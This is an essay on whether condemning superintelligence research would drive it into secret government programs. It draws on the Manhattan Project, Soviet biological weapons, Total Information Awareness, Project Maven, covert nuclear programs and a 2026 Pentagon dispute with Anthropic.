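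Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and other agents passed information to Soviet intelligence, starting in the summer of 1942 by Gosling's account. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin hardly reacted. The project's own historians wrote in 1944 that security officers had stopped any substantial espionage, but Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that they were wrong. The espionage succeeded despite more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, a count given in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Even the physicists' early self-censorship gave the Soviets a clue, because a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles about the atomic nucleus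 and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Carson's idea that rivals may know more than the public about a secret program fits the Manhattan Project rather well, except that the American government didn't realize how much its rival knew.

Many American physicists outside the project had also guessed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, testified in 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country knew by 1944 what his laboratory was doing. They kept quiet because they thought talking would hurt the country. A secret superintelligence program would need the same discretion from outside researchers, and a taboo would make it harder to get.

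### Dissent inside the project

The Americans feared a German bomb, but Germany's program had foundered by mid-1942 and never got past the laboratory stage. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, from an intelligence mission called Alsos. The American project continued, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the reactors at Hanford, Washington, in February 1945. In April, the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) justified the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and said that America would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. The second reason would have applied whatever Germany had done, and it had no obvious end date. But the war against Japan was still killing people, so momentum wasn't the only reason the project continued.

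Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, resigned as soon as he learned, toward the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before, he recalls in the biographical account *Joseph Rotblat*. He thought this removed his reason for being there. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure became clear. Officials showed his superior a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey out. Officials also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009).

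The order to keep quiet probably did more to protect the project than the dossier did, because physicists at Los Alamos who shared Rotblat's doubts had no way of learning that he had acted on them. A public resignation would have shown them that they weren't alone. Even then, it's not clear that many would have followed him, since plenty of scientists sincerely believed the bomb would save lives.

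Dissent was stronger at the project's laboratory in Chicago, where the main technical problems were largely solved and people had time to think, as CERN Courier explains. In June 1945 a committee there led by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan, and argued that only international control could prevent an arms race. Four of the project's senior scientists considered the proposal and advised against a demonstration, and on 21 June the committee that advised the government on using the bomb agreed with them.

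Szilard then tried to reach the president. His first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. He wrote in a cover letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other sites that the world blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and that scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have much less excuse. He softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), allowed use of the bomb if Japan refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Szilard and 69 others signed it on 17 July, the day after the first test explosion.

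According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard's petition went from Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, to Nichols and then to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for ways to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents a letter in which Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard.

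Truman would probably have bombed Hiroshima even if he had read the petition, because his advisers had already considered and rejected the main alternative. But outside a classified program, 70 scientists whose superiors ignored them could have gone to a newspaper or a senator. The petition opens by referring to discoveries "of which the people of the United States are not aware", and the signers would have broken the law by disclosing them.

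This history is little evidence for or against Miller's theory that a strong enough taboo would bind soldiers and engineers as well as companies. Atomic bombs were not taboo when these scientists joined, and most of the petitioners objected to dropping the bomb on Japan, not to having built it. The case does suggest that a taboo has to reach people before they are recruited, because once these scientists were inside the project, their doubts went to Groves.

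### Safety checks without outsiders

The project's best-known safety question was whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air, which would release more heat and spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, said in a 1991 interview that Teller brought the idea to him and others (published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). They worked through it and concluded that it wouldn't happen.

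Teller and two colleagues later wrote up the calculation, which compares the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose, mainly as radiation. They found that the losses would be greater, so the fire would go out, even for bombs far larger than anyone was then planning. IFPAN, a Polish physics institute, dates the report to 1946, though popular accounts sometimes place it before the first test. The report still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and there were no experiments to support it, as quoted by the historian Alex Wellerstein on Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

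The physicists were right, and it's hard to think of anyone alive in 1945 who was better qualified to check. However, everyone who checked worked for the project, and nobody outside it could ask how large the safety margin was or whether it was enough. That was tolerable because the physics of burning air was fairly well understood. No one can yet calculate whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, so there would be much less reason to trust a few insiders who said it was safe.

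The first reactor is a less flattering example of internal review, which worked but came only after the reactor was well under way. In 1942 Compton had it built under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago without telling Groves or the committee that oversaw his work. When they found out that November, they had to consider whether a runaway chain reaction could happen in the middle of a large city. Groves and several scientists spent a few days satisfying themselves that the danger was small, and the reactor ran without trouble on 2 December.

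Compartmentalization could also keep safety information from the people who needed it. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that staff at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned that their solutions might start an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* gives reasons to doubt that the danger was real. The staff had already designed their equipment with the hazard in mind, and later measurements showed that it would have been safe. They still adopted the larger safety margin the visitor recommended, which they would not have heard about under strict compartmentalization.

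Szilard thought the same rules had slowed the whole project. He told senators that without the rules, the Americans would have realized in 1940 that they could produce enough of the right uranium, and would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was campaigning against Army control at the time, so he may have exaggerated. But he had at least one good example. The Navy had developed its own method of enriching uranium, and Groves knew about its pilot plant by December 1942, but the project didn't adopt the method until 1944. By Szilard's account, at least two scientists had broken the rules to pass the information along before that happened. Even so, the project produced a working bomb less than three years after Groves was appointed.

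### Secrecy and ownership after the war

After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have kept a strong military role in atomic research and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge lobbied against it, Truman dropped his support, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control of the whole field to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

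The scientists won civilian control but not openness. An early draft of the new bill would have restricted engineering but not basic science. Congress couldn't find a workable way to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made it more cautious. The final Act allowed the death penalty for people who disclosed atomic secrets intending to injure the United States.

Under the Act, the Commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. No other "person" could own such a plant or make an atomic weapon without authorization. The Act's definition of a person includes companies, universities and even other federal agencies, but not the Commission itself. Ball fears a very similar arrangement for superintelligence, in which everyone is prohibited from building it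 except one official builder. The Commission's exemption depended on the definition of "person", and whether the Sanders and Casar bill covers the government may likewise depend on what "entity" means.

The Act's rules on information were even more unusual. They restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. This data was secret as soon as someone thought of it, which lawyers and officials call "born classified". Ordinary military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act's rules applied to private citizens too, so a physicist working alone at home could be forbidden to share her own idea.

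Congress did give itself more access to information than it had during the war. The Act created a joint committee of eighteen senators and representatives and ordered the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". A legislature can therefore monitor a secret program, although members who learn something alarming may not be able to tell voters.

In 1954 Congress partly opened the field because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian reactors with friendly countries. The new law let far more information reach industry by allowing officials to declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk", an easier test than the old one of doing no harm to security. But atomic information was still classified from birth, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept all weapons-usable material in government ownership. Private companies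 could own it only after another law in 1964, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The 1954 Act has been amended many times and is still in force. Atomic energy thus began as a state monopoly and slowly opened to companies, the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts for AI.

The government also found that it could control private information only with some cooperation. In 1950, at the Commission's request, Scientific American cut several sentences from an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium, and they did. But in 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, refused to withdraw an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government won a temporary court order blocking publication, then dropped the case when others published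 much the same information.

### Differences from AI

In 1940 there were no atomic companies with customers, shareholders or lobbyists, so the government only had to outbid some charitable foundations. When Congress claimed ownership of the plants in 1946, it was mostly keeping what the Army had already built. A government that wanted to take over frontier AI would have to deal with valuable companies whose products people use every day, which makes seizure much harder. Stigma could make those companies' staff and assets cheaper, or remove the companies as rivals to a government program. Neither could have happened in the 1940s, so the Manhattan Project can't test either mechanism.

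However, the government may not need to seize anything. The Army hired private companies to build and run most of its plants. Groves appealed to the patriotism of the managers of DuPont, a chemical company. They resisted and warned that the plutonium plan would probably not succeed in time, but they took the job. An AI company could accept a classified contract in the same way.

Knowledge about AI would be much harder to keep secret than knowledge about the atomic bomb was. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that the born-classified rule suited atomic energy because the government controlled everything from the mines to the finished bombs, and almost all the information originated in its own facilities. Conventional weapons relied on ideas from private firms, so officials had to classify them piece by piece. AI resembles conventional weapons in this respect. Researchers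 have already published a great deal about how to build it, and outsiders can work out much of what a partial account omits. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania did this in early 1946 with the government's official public report on the bomb, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts.

AI development also differs from the Manhattan Project in its physical requirements. Uranium ore came from a few places, and purifying it took enormous factories that were difficult to hide and easy to guard. Levin and Maas point out that computing can be spread over many sites, and that a government could secretly support private developers without gathering them in one place. A secret AI program might therefore be easier to conceal than Los Alamos was, but a government would find it harder to keep a monopoly on the technology.

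Levin and Maas also assumed in 2020 that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be too expensive for private companies. That is no longer true, since Ball now describes $100 billion data centers as a normal investment. The American bomb would not have been built without government money, but a government that wants superintelligence today can let investors pay for it and then buy or commandeer the result. This gives the government a reason to leave the companies alone until they are nearly finished.

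When a government starts a crash program may depend on how close the goal looks. Levin and Maas argue that no amount of money could have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems the engineers had to solve. Once scientists have identified the engineering problems, more money speeds up the work, and a government's attitude can change suddenly. Roosevelt's government spent $6,000 on uranium in early 1940 and approved a crash program less than two years later, mostly because it had learned from the British report what to build. With superintelligence, officials would learn what to build from the companies' progress. If stigma slowed the companies down, officials might take longer to conclude that superintelligence was within reach, and a secret program would start later.

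## What happened to other condemned programs

Activities that treaty signatories, legislators or a company's own staff tried to stop are better evidence of what condemnation does to a program than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project is poor evidence because nobody had condemned atomic physics when Roosevelt's government took it over. For each activity that people did try to stop, it matters who had been doing the work, whether it became secret afterwards, how outsiders found out, and how long that took.

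### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive measures such as vaccines. The Army had worked on these weapons since the Second World War. Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is close to what campaigners now say about superintelligence. But the United States could easily spare them because it had thousands of nuclear warheads. His government also thought they "lacked military usefulness", according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

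American and foreign journalists watched the Army dispose of its biological agents and munitions, and cancer researchers moved into its former laboratories. The National Security Archive (2001) published the Army's official history of the program with declassified documents on Nixon's decision to end it. Soviet intelligence had good reason to look for a secret successor but apparently never found one.

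After giving up its own biological weapons, Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments dropped a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. Both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. But at the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved an enormous expansion of its offensive program.

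The treaty probably didn't cause that expansion, although Soviet officials knew the treaty was coming. According to Zilinskas, the program had achieved so little by the late 1960s that the military considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with friends in the Politburo, rescued it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the new program's most influential advocate. If stigma cut off commercial money for AI, some researchers might also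 turn to the military for funding.

The American renunciation may also have made the Soviet program more attractive. Slides on the program's history from the University of Maryland (2013) suggest that Soviet officials saw a chance to gain an advantage once the United States had quit. Others didn't believe it had. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

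American agencies had encouraged this disbelief. Since about 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to pass on the claim that the United States still had a covert offensive program. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in 1971 and had it stopped. Leitenberg calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish", but he found no mention of it in the Soviet documents from 1986 to 1992 that he obtained. The false information may have helped the Soviets justify their own secret program, though nobody has shown that it did. If American companies stopped work on superintelligence, Chinese officials might suspect that the work had moved to a classified laboratory, whether or not it had.

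The new Soviet program relied on genetic engineering, the technology used in the recombinant DNA experiments that Western biologists paused in the 1970s. The pause didn't keep the technique out of Soviet weapons laboratories, but it didn't push the technique into them either, because the Soviet decision came first.

### How the Soviet program stayed hidden

The treaty made the Soviet government work harder to hide its program. Zilinskas reports that officials classified biological weapons even more highly than nuclear weapons because international law was about to forbid them. That fits Poznansky's theory that leaders conceal what they can't legally justify.

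Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made pharmaceuticals. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a complex of nearly 50 research and production sites that included Biopreparat and institutes under the Academy of Sciences and the agriculture and health ministries. Five military facilities worked alongside them.

Each Biopreparat institute had layered cover stories, which insiders called legends. Officials told local people that the institute did civilian research, and about 15% of the work was civilian to make this believable. Employees with some clearance were told that the rest was defense against foreign germ weapons. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive, though one scientist who worked on the program said that only a child could have failed to guess. At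 Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance, according to the University of Maryland slides.

The slides also describe how the government hid the taboo itself from many of the staff. The newspaper *Pravda* announced that the convention had taken effect but didn't print the provisions that stated what it banned. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. Military scientists did know about it, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating and that they had a duty to defend the Motherland. This is a serious problem for Miller's theory that a strong taboo would bind a state's own engineers. Scientists who didn't know about the ban couldn't refuse to break it, and the others believed they had an excuse. It would be much harder to keep Western AI researchers ignorant, but officials could easily tell them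 that China was cheating.

In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a vent filter. Spores drifted over the south of the city and killed at least 68 people (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The military didn't tell local health authorities what the disease was. The authorities might have saved more people if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

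The news reached the West six months later, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back through satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound, both of which they had apparently overlooked. An American professor who was living in the city at the time said he had noticed nothing unusual.

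Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A committee of American intelligence agencies concluded in 1980 that the Soviets very probably still had an active weapons program at the site. The State Department dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production, according to its *Intelligence Assessment*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked for advice, found the meat story plausible and told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He changed his mind only after he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Well-informed outsiders had disagreed for more than a decade about an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city.

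Some American scientists pointed out during the 1980s that even proof of a leak wouldn't have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because the treaty allowed defensive research. A ban on superintelligence that let agencies study dangerous systems for defensive purposes would create a similar ambiguity.

Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party's regional chief in 1979, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the anthrax plant scrapped after the accident, but that its laboratories "were simply moved". The new plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

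The accident had raised suspicions, but a defector exposed the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a major Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. According to FAS, he described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

The British and American governments didn't publish what Pasechnik told them. According to the slides, they assured Soviet officials in 1990 that they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Carson's theory that rivals often keep each other's secrets would predict this. The theory fits the years before Pasechnik less well, because the Reagan administration loudly and publicly accused the Soviets throughout the 1980s.

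British and American leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it. He had limited control over it because military officers habitually lied to him, and by one account only four people in the country knew everything about it. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, first to President Bush and then publicly. He banned the program by decree but left the officers who had run it in their jobs.

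Nobody outside Russia knows whether the work ever ended. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the United States maintains Russia has an offensive program that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* reports that a scientific facility on an island closed to the public has ties to an institute accused of developing biological weapons.

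Critics of a ban on superintelligence can fairly cite the Soviet program as proof that a state can sign a ban and break it on a huge scale for nearly two decades. But this treaty had no inspections, and even its supporters could see that cheating would be easy. The case is also weak evidence for displacement in the sense used here, because the Soviet state had been developing germ weapons in secret since 1928. The ban made that program more secret but didn't take anything out of private hands.

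Both countries signed the treaty, so it can't explain why they behaved so differently. The American military had concluded that it could do without biological weapons, while influential people in Moscow had just discovered a use for them. If this explains the difference, a government's response to a ban on superintelligence would depend heavily on whether its officials thought the technology was worth having, and many officials plainly think it is.

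### Total Information Awareness

An American program from the early 2000s comes closer to what critics of a taboo fear. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started a project called Total Information Awareness. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003) describes it as an effort to combine new tools for detecting and anticipating terrorist attacks. DARPA planned to search credit card, medical, travel and police records, among other records. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, directed the project. Controversy broke out in late 2002, and renaming the project Terrorism Information Awareness didn't help.

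In September 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness (TIA) and ordered Poindexter's office "terminated immediately", as Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported. The law did not ban the technology, and it exempted tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence" that had separate funding in the intelligence budget. Mark's *Congress Kills TIA Program* (2003) noted that intelligence agencies could still use what the project had developed. Before the president signed the bill, EFF, a digital rights group, warned in *Total/Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA)* (2003) that it was too early to call the program dead.

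The warning was right. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris, using documents and intelligence sources, revealed that two of the most important parts had moved to a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. One was the prototype that tied all the other tools together. In 2002 a consulting firm run by former defense officials had won a $19 million contract to build it. Government Executive's *Controversial counter-terror program lives on* (2006) reports that officials changed the names of key projects, apparently to disguise them, but the funding continued, often under the same contracts. That month Senator Ron Wyden asked the heads of the intelligence agencies in a public hearing whether they had taken over some of Poindexter's projects. Democracy Now! later broadcast the exchange. Wyden sat on the Intelligence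 Committee, so he may have known the answer and wanted it on the record.

The move may have made the tools more dangerous. The prototype included technology to protect privacy, and *TIA Lives On* (Harris, 2006) reported that the new managers may have dropped or reduced it. If they did, the campaign for privacy contributed to weaker privacy protections.

Total Information Awareness is the clearest precedent for the exemption mechanism described above. Public disgust led to a law that exempted intelligence work, and the work continued out of public view. No official had to break the law or hide anything from all of Congress. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported in 2003 that the committee had let some programs continue under other agencies, so at least some lawmakers had agreed to this.

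It's less clear how much the condemnation changed. The NSA might well have wanted these tools anyway, in which case there would have been a secret version sooner or later, and Congress mostly closed the open one. The work was also already a military project, and it moved from an agency that Congress and the press could examine fairly easily to one they could not.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is more relevant to AI companies, because the people who condemned it worked for one. The Pentagon started the project in April 2017 to have AI find people and vehicles in drone video. Google tried to conceal its contract for the project by working through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Its executives played the deal down as worth $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Google presumably expected a bad reaction.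 If so, the prospect of stigma led to some secrecy before anyone had protested.

Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. Several employees resigned and thousands more signed a petition against it (The Intercept, 2019). In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

But Project Maven continued. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in. Palantir, a data analysis company whose business with the Pentagon had seemed to be fading,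 took the largest role.

By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract exceeded $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The software that grew out of Project Maven has perhaps 80,000 users. In 2026 it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

The protest may have slowed Maven for a while. The Center for Public Integrity described a Defense Department "reeling" from Google's decision and trying to win over Silicon Valley. One member of the Maven team, who had an obvious reason to blame Google, later argued that without the delay, an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would not have killed ten civilians. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018 alone, so any delay can't have been very long.

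After Google left Maven, the Pentagon hired other companies, which was quicker than building its own AI laboratory. In 2022 it gave part of Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, but contractors went on supplying much of the technology. If stigma drove one frontier developer out of superintelligence research, its place would similarly be most likely to go to a competitor that cared less about its reputation. Belrose's point about careless researchers applies to companies too. A government laboratory becomes a more plausible successor if every capable company withdraws, and nothing like that happened in 2018.

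Maven did become harder for outsiders to examine. Its budget is classified, and soon after the controversy the project became exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets journalists and others ask for government records. Officials may have wanted to avoid another scandal, but they also had ordinary military reasons for secrecy once the software was helping to choose targets. Either way, the work became more secret while companies were still doing it, so a campaigner who watched only for government takeovers would have missed the change.

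Google's employees objected to working for the military, not to AI in general. The stigma they attached to military work pushed the company away from the state, which is the opposite of driving development into government programs. Some people at frontier developers still feel this way. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori left over the company's current military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse. A classified superintelligence program would have trouble hiring people like her, and a campaign that made superintelligence itself shameful would make hiring them even harder.

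Google dropped its promise about weapons less than seven years after making it, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Stigma that depends on a company's staff can weaken as the staff change or as managers learn to ignore their petitions.

### Covert nuclear programs

The history of nuclear weapons since the Manhattan Project suggests that continuing forbidden work in secret is harder than the cases so far make it look. The political scientist Vipin Narang studied how countries have pursued the bomb and sorted them partly by how openly they did it. Some, which he calls sprinters, race for it openly, while others hide their work. A third group is protected by a great power that tolerates the program for its own reasons, as the United States did with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

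Of the ten states that tried to develop a nuclear bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to a 2024 NDU Press review of Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*. South Africa later dismantled its weapons and announced in 1993 that it had built them. States that hide a nuclear program run a serious risk of sanctions or military attack if discovered. Narang still expects many future nuclear aspirants to hide because most of them will be too vulnerable to do anything else, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book.

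One success in ten attempts is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but ten cases are too few to estimate the odds precisely. If every hider had the same chance of success, this result would be statistically compatible with a true chance anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The count also depends on how the cases are categorized. Pakistan denied that it was building a bomb and got one, but Narang counts it as a protected state rather than a hider.

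A bigger problem is that stronger powers could punish most of the countries that hid their programs. Narang considers open sprinting an option only for major powers, since nobody can safely stop them. The United States and China are the most likely to build superintelligence, and neither has to fear an air raid on its data centers as a small country would. Narang's findings therefore suggest that a treaty could restrain smaller states if the great powers wanted it to, but they give much less reason to think it could restrain the great powers themselves.

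Enforcement also worked partly because it suited the enforcers. Countries with nuclear weapons stopped others from getting them and kept their own. Under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, the United States and China would have to police a technology that they had also given up, and they might be less willing to do so.

### Comparing the cases

| Program and condemnation | Who ran it before | Did it become secret? | How outsiders found out | How long that took |
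|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, renounced in 1969 | The Army | No, the offensive work stopped | The government announced it, and journalists watched the destruction | No delay |
| Soviet biological weapons, banned in 1972 | The Soviet state | It was secret already, and became larger and more secret | An accident, defectors and an official admission | 7 years to the first reports of the accident, 17 to the first defector, 20 to the admission |
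| Total Information Awareness, defunded in 2003 | DARPA and its contractors | Parts of it did, legally | A journalist obtained documents and found sources | About two and a half years |
| Project Maven, which Google left in 2018 | The Pentagon, with Google and other companies | Partly, while still in contractors' hands | Reporters revealed Google's role, and a book later described the project | 11 months from the project's start for Google's role, about 9 years for the book |
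| Ten covert nuclear programs | Governments | Yes, by design | Varied; South Africa announced its own | Varied |

Governments ran or commissioned every program in the table before anyone condemned it. States usually develop weapons and mass surveillance first because these have few private customers. But frontier AI began in private companies, and there is hardly any precedent for a condemned private industry's work moving into a classified program.

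In the closest case, four companies gave up uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, which left the government with the kind of monopoly Ball fears. But they stopped because of an official request, not because anyone had shamed them.

These cases support two of the five links in the displacement argument fairly well: governments often still want a condemned technology, and they are willing to classify it. The cases provide almost no evidence on whether stigma would shrink private work on superintelligence, or whether the people and equipment would then move to the government. They also don't support the idea that governments always continue. Nixon stopped a working program even though a rival was expected to have a bigger one and he could easily have cheated.

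### The selection problem

The known cases in the table are not a representative sample of condemned programs, so counting them cannot show that such programs usually carry on in secret. Two biases skew the count, in opposite directions.

Any table of secret programs leaves out the ones nobody has discovered. Western intelligence missed the Soviet germ program's production of weapons until news of the Sverdlovsk accident leaked out, and it badly underestimated the program's size until Pasechnik defected. If the filter in the plant's vent had been replaced and Pasechnik had been content to stay, historians might still list the 1972 convention as a success. The secret programs we know about are probably the unlucky or badly run ones, and a small program with loyal staff may never be discovered.

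Programs that really ended are also easy to overlook, because closures get little coverage. Britain gave up its biological weapons without announcing it, and even specialists are unsure exactly when. Officials presumably reject many other projects early because they would look terrible in the press, and these leave few records. The restraint that a taboo is supposed to produce is therefore very hard to observe.

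Suppose governments condemned twenty programs, of which ten stopped and ten continued in secret. If outsiders discovered five of the secret programs, and historians wrote about only two of those that stopped, the record would show that five out of seven continued, or 71%. If outsiders discovered only one of the secret programs, the record would show one out of three, or 33%. The true figure is 50% in both cases, and someone who had only the record couldn't tell whether its figure was too high or too low.

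The same problem affects estimates of how long secrets last. The 17 years between the Soviet signature and Pasechnik's defection, and the two and a half years before Harris's article, come from programs that someone exposed. Counting any that are still hidden would raise the average, perhaps by a lot.

A lack of public evidence doesn't justify critics of a taboo in assuming that more secret programs must exist, or campaigners in assuming that governments complied. The cases show that some outcomes are possible, such as a legislature defunding a program and exempting its successor in the same law. They don't show how likely such outcomes would be with superintelligence, which depends more on what governments are already doing with AI.

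## What has drawn the US government into frontier AI since 2025

The US government was using frontier AI for secret work before the current campaign against superintelligence began. Anthropic put its model Claude on the government's classified networks in June 2024, sixteen months before the Future of Life Institute published its statement, and says it was the first frontier developer to do so. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, which it called "a new chapter" in its support for national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026).

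The government had also begun to claim authority over AI companies. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and details of their largest computing clusters. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this was far from seizure but established that officials could demand special access to information about frontier AI. If stigma has had an effect since October 2025, it should appear as a change from this earlier trend.

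The government did become much more involved in 2026. Whether this supports the displacement claim depends on why officials took each step.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use".

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's AI. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software without the company's agreement.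 The disagreement was about who sets the limits on Claude, Anthropic's model, in classified settings. DW described the demand as opening the technology to use in a "classified setting", but Claude had already been in such settings for well over a year.

Amodei refused. Anthropic called the threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon's position makes more sense than that suggests, because relying on a supplier for something essential is risky if the supplier might withhold it.

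At the end of that week, Trump announced that federal agencies would remove Anthropic from their systems, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI, all at about the same time. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received such a designation before. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower than the announcements. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover, because it was in the middle of major combat operations.

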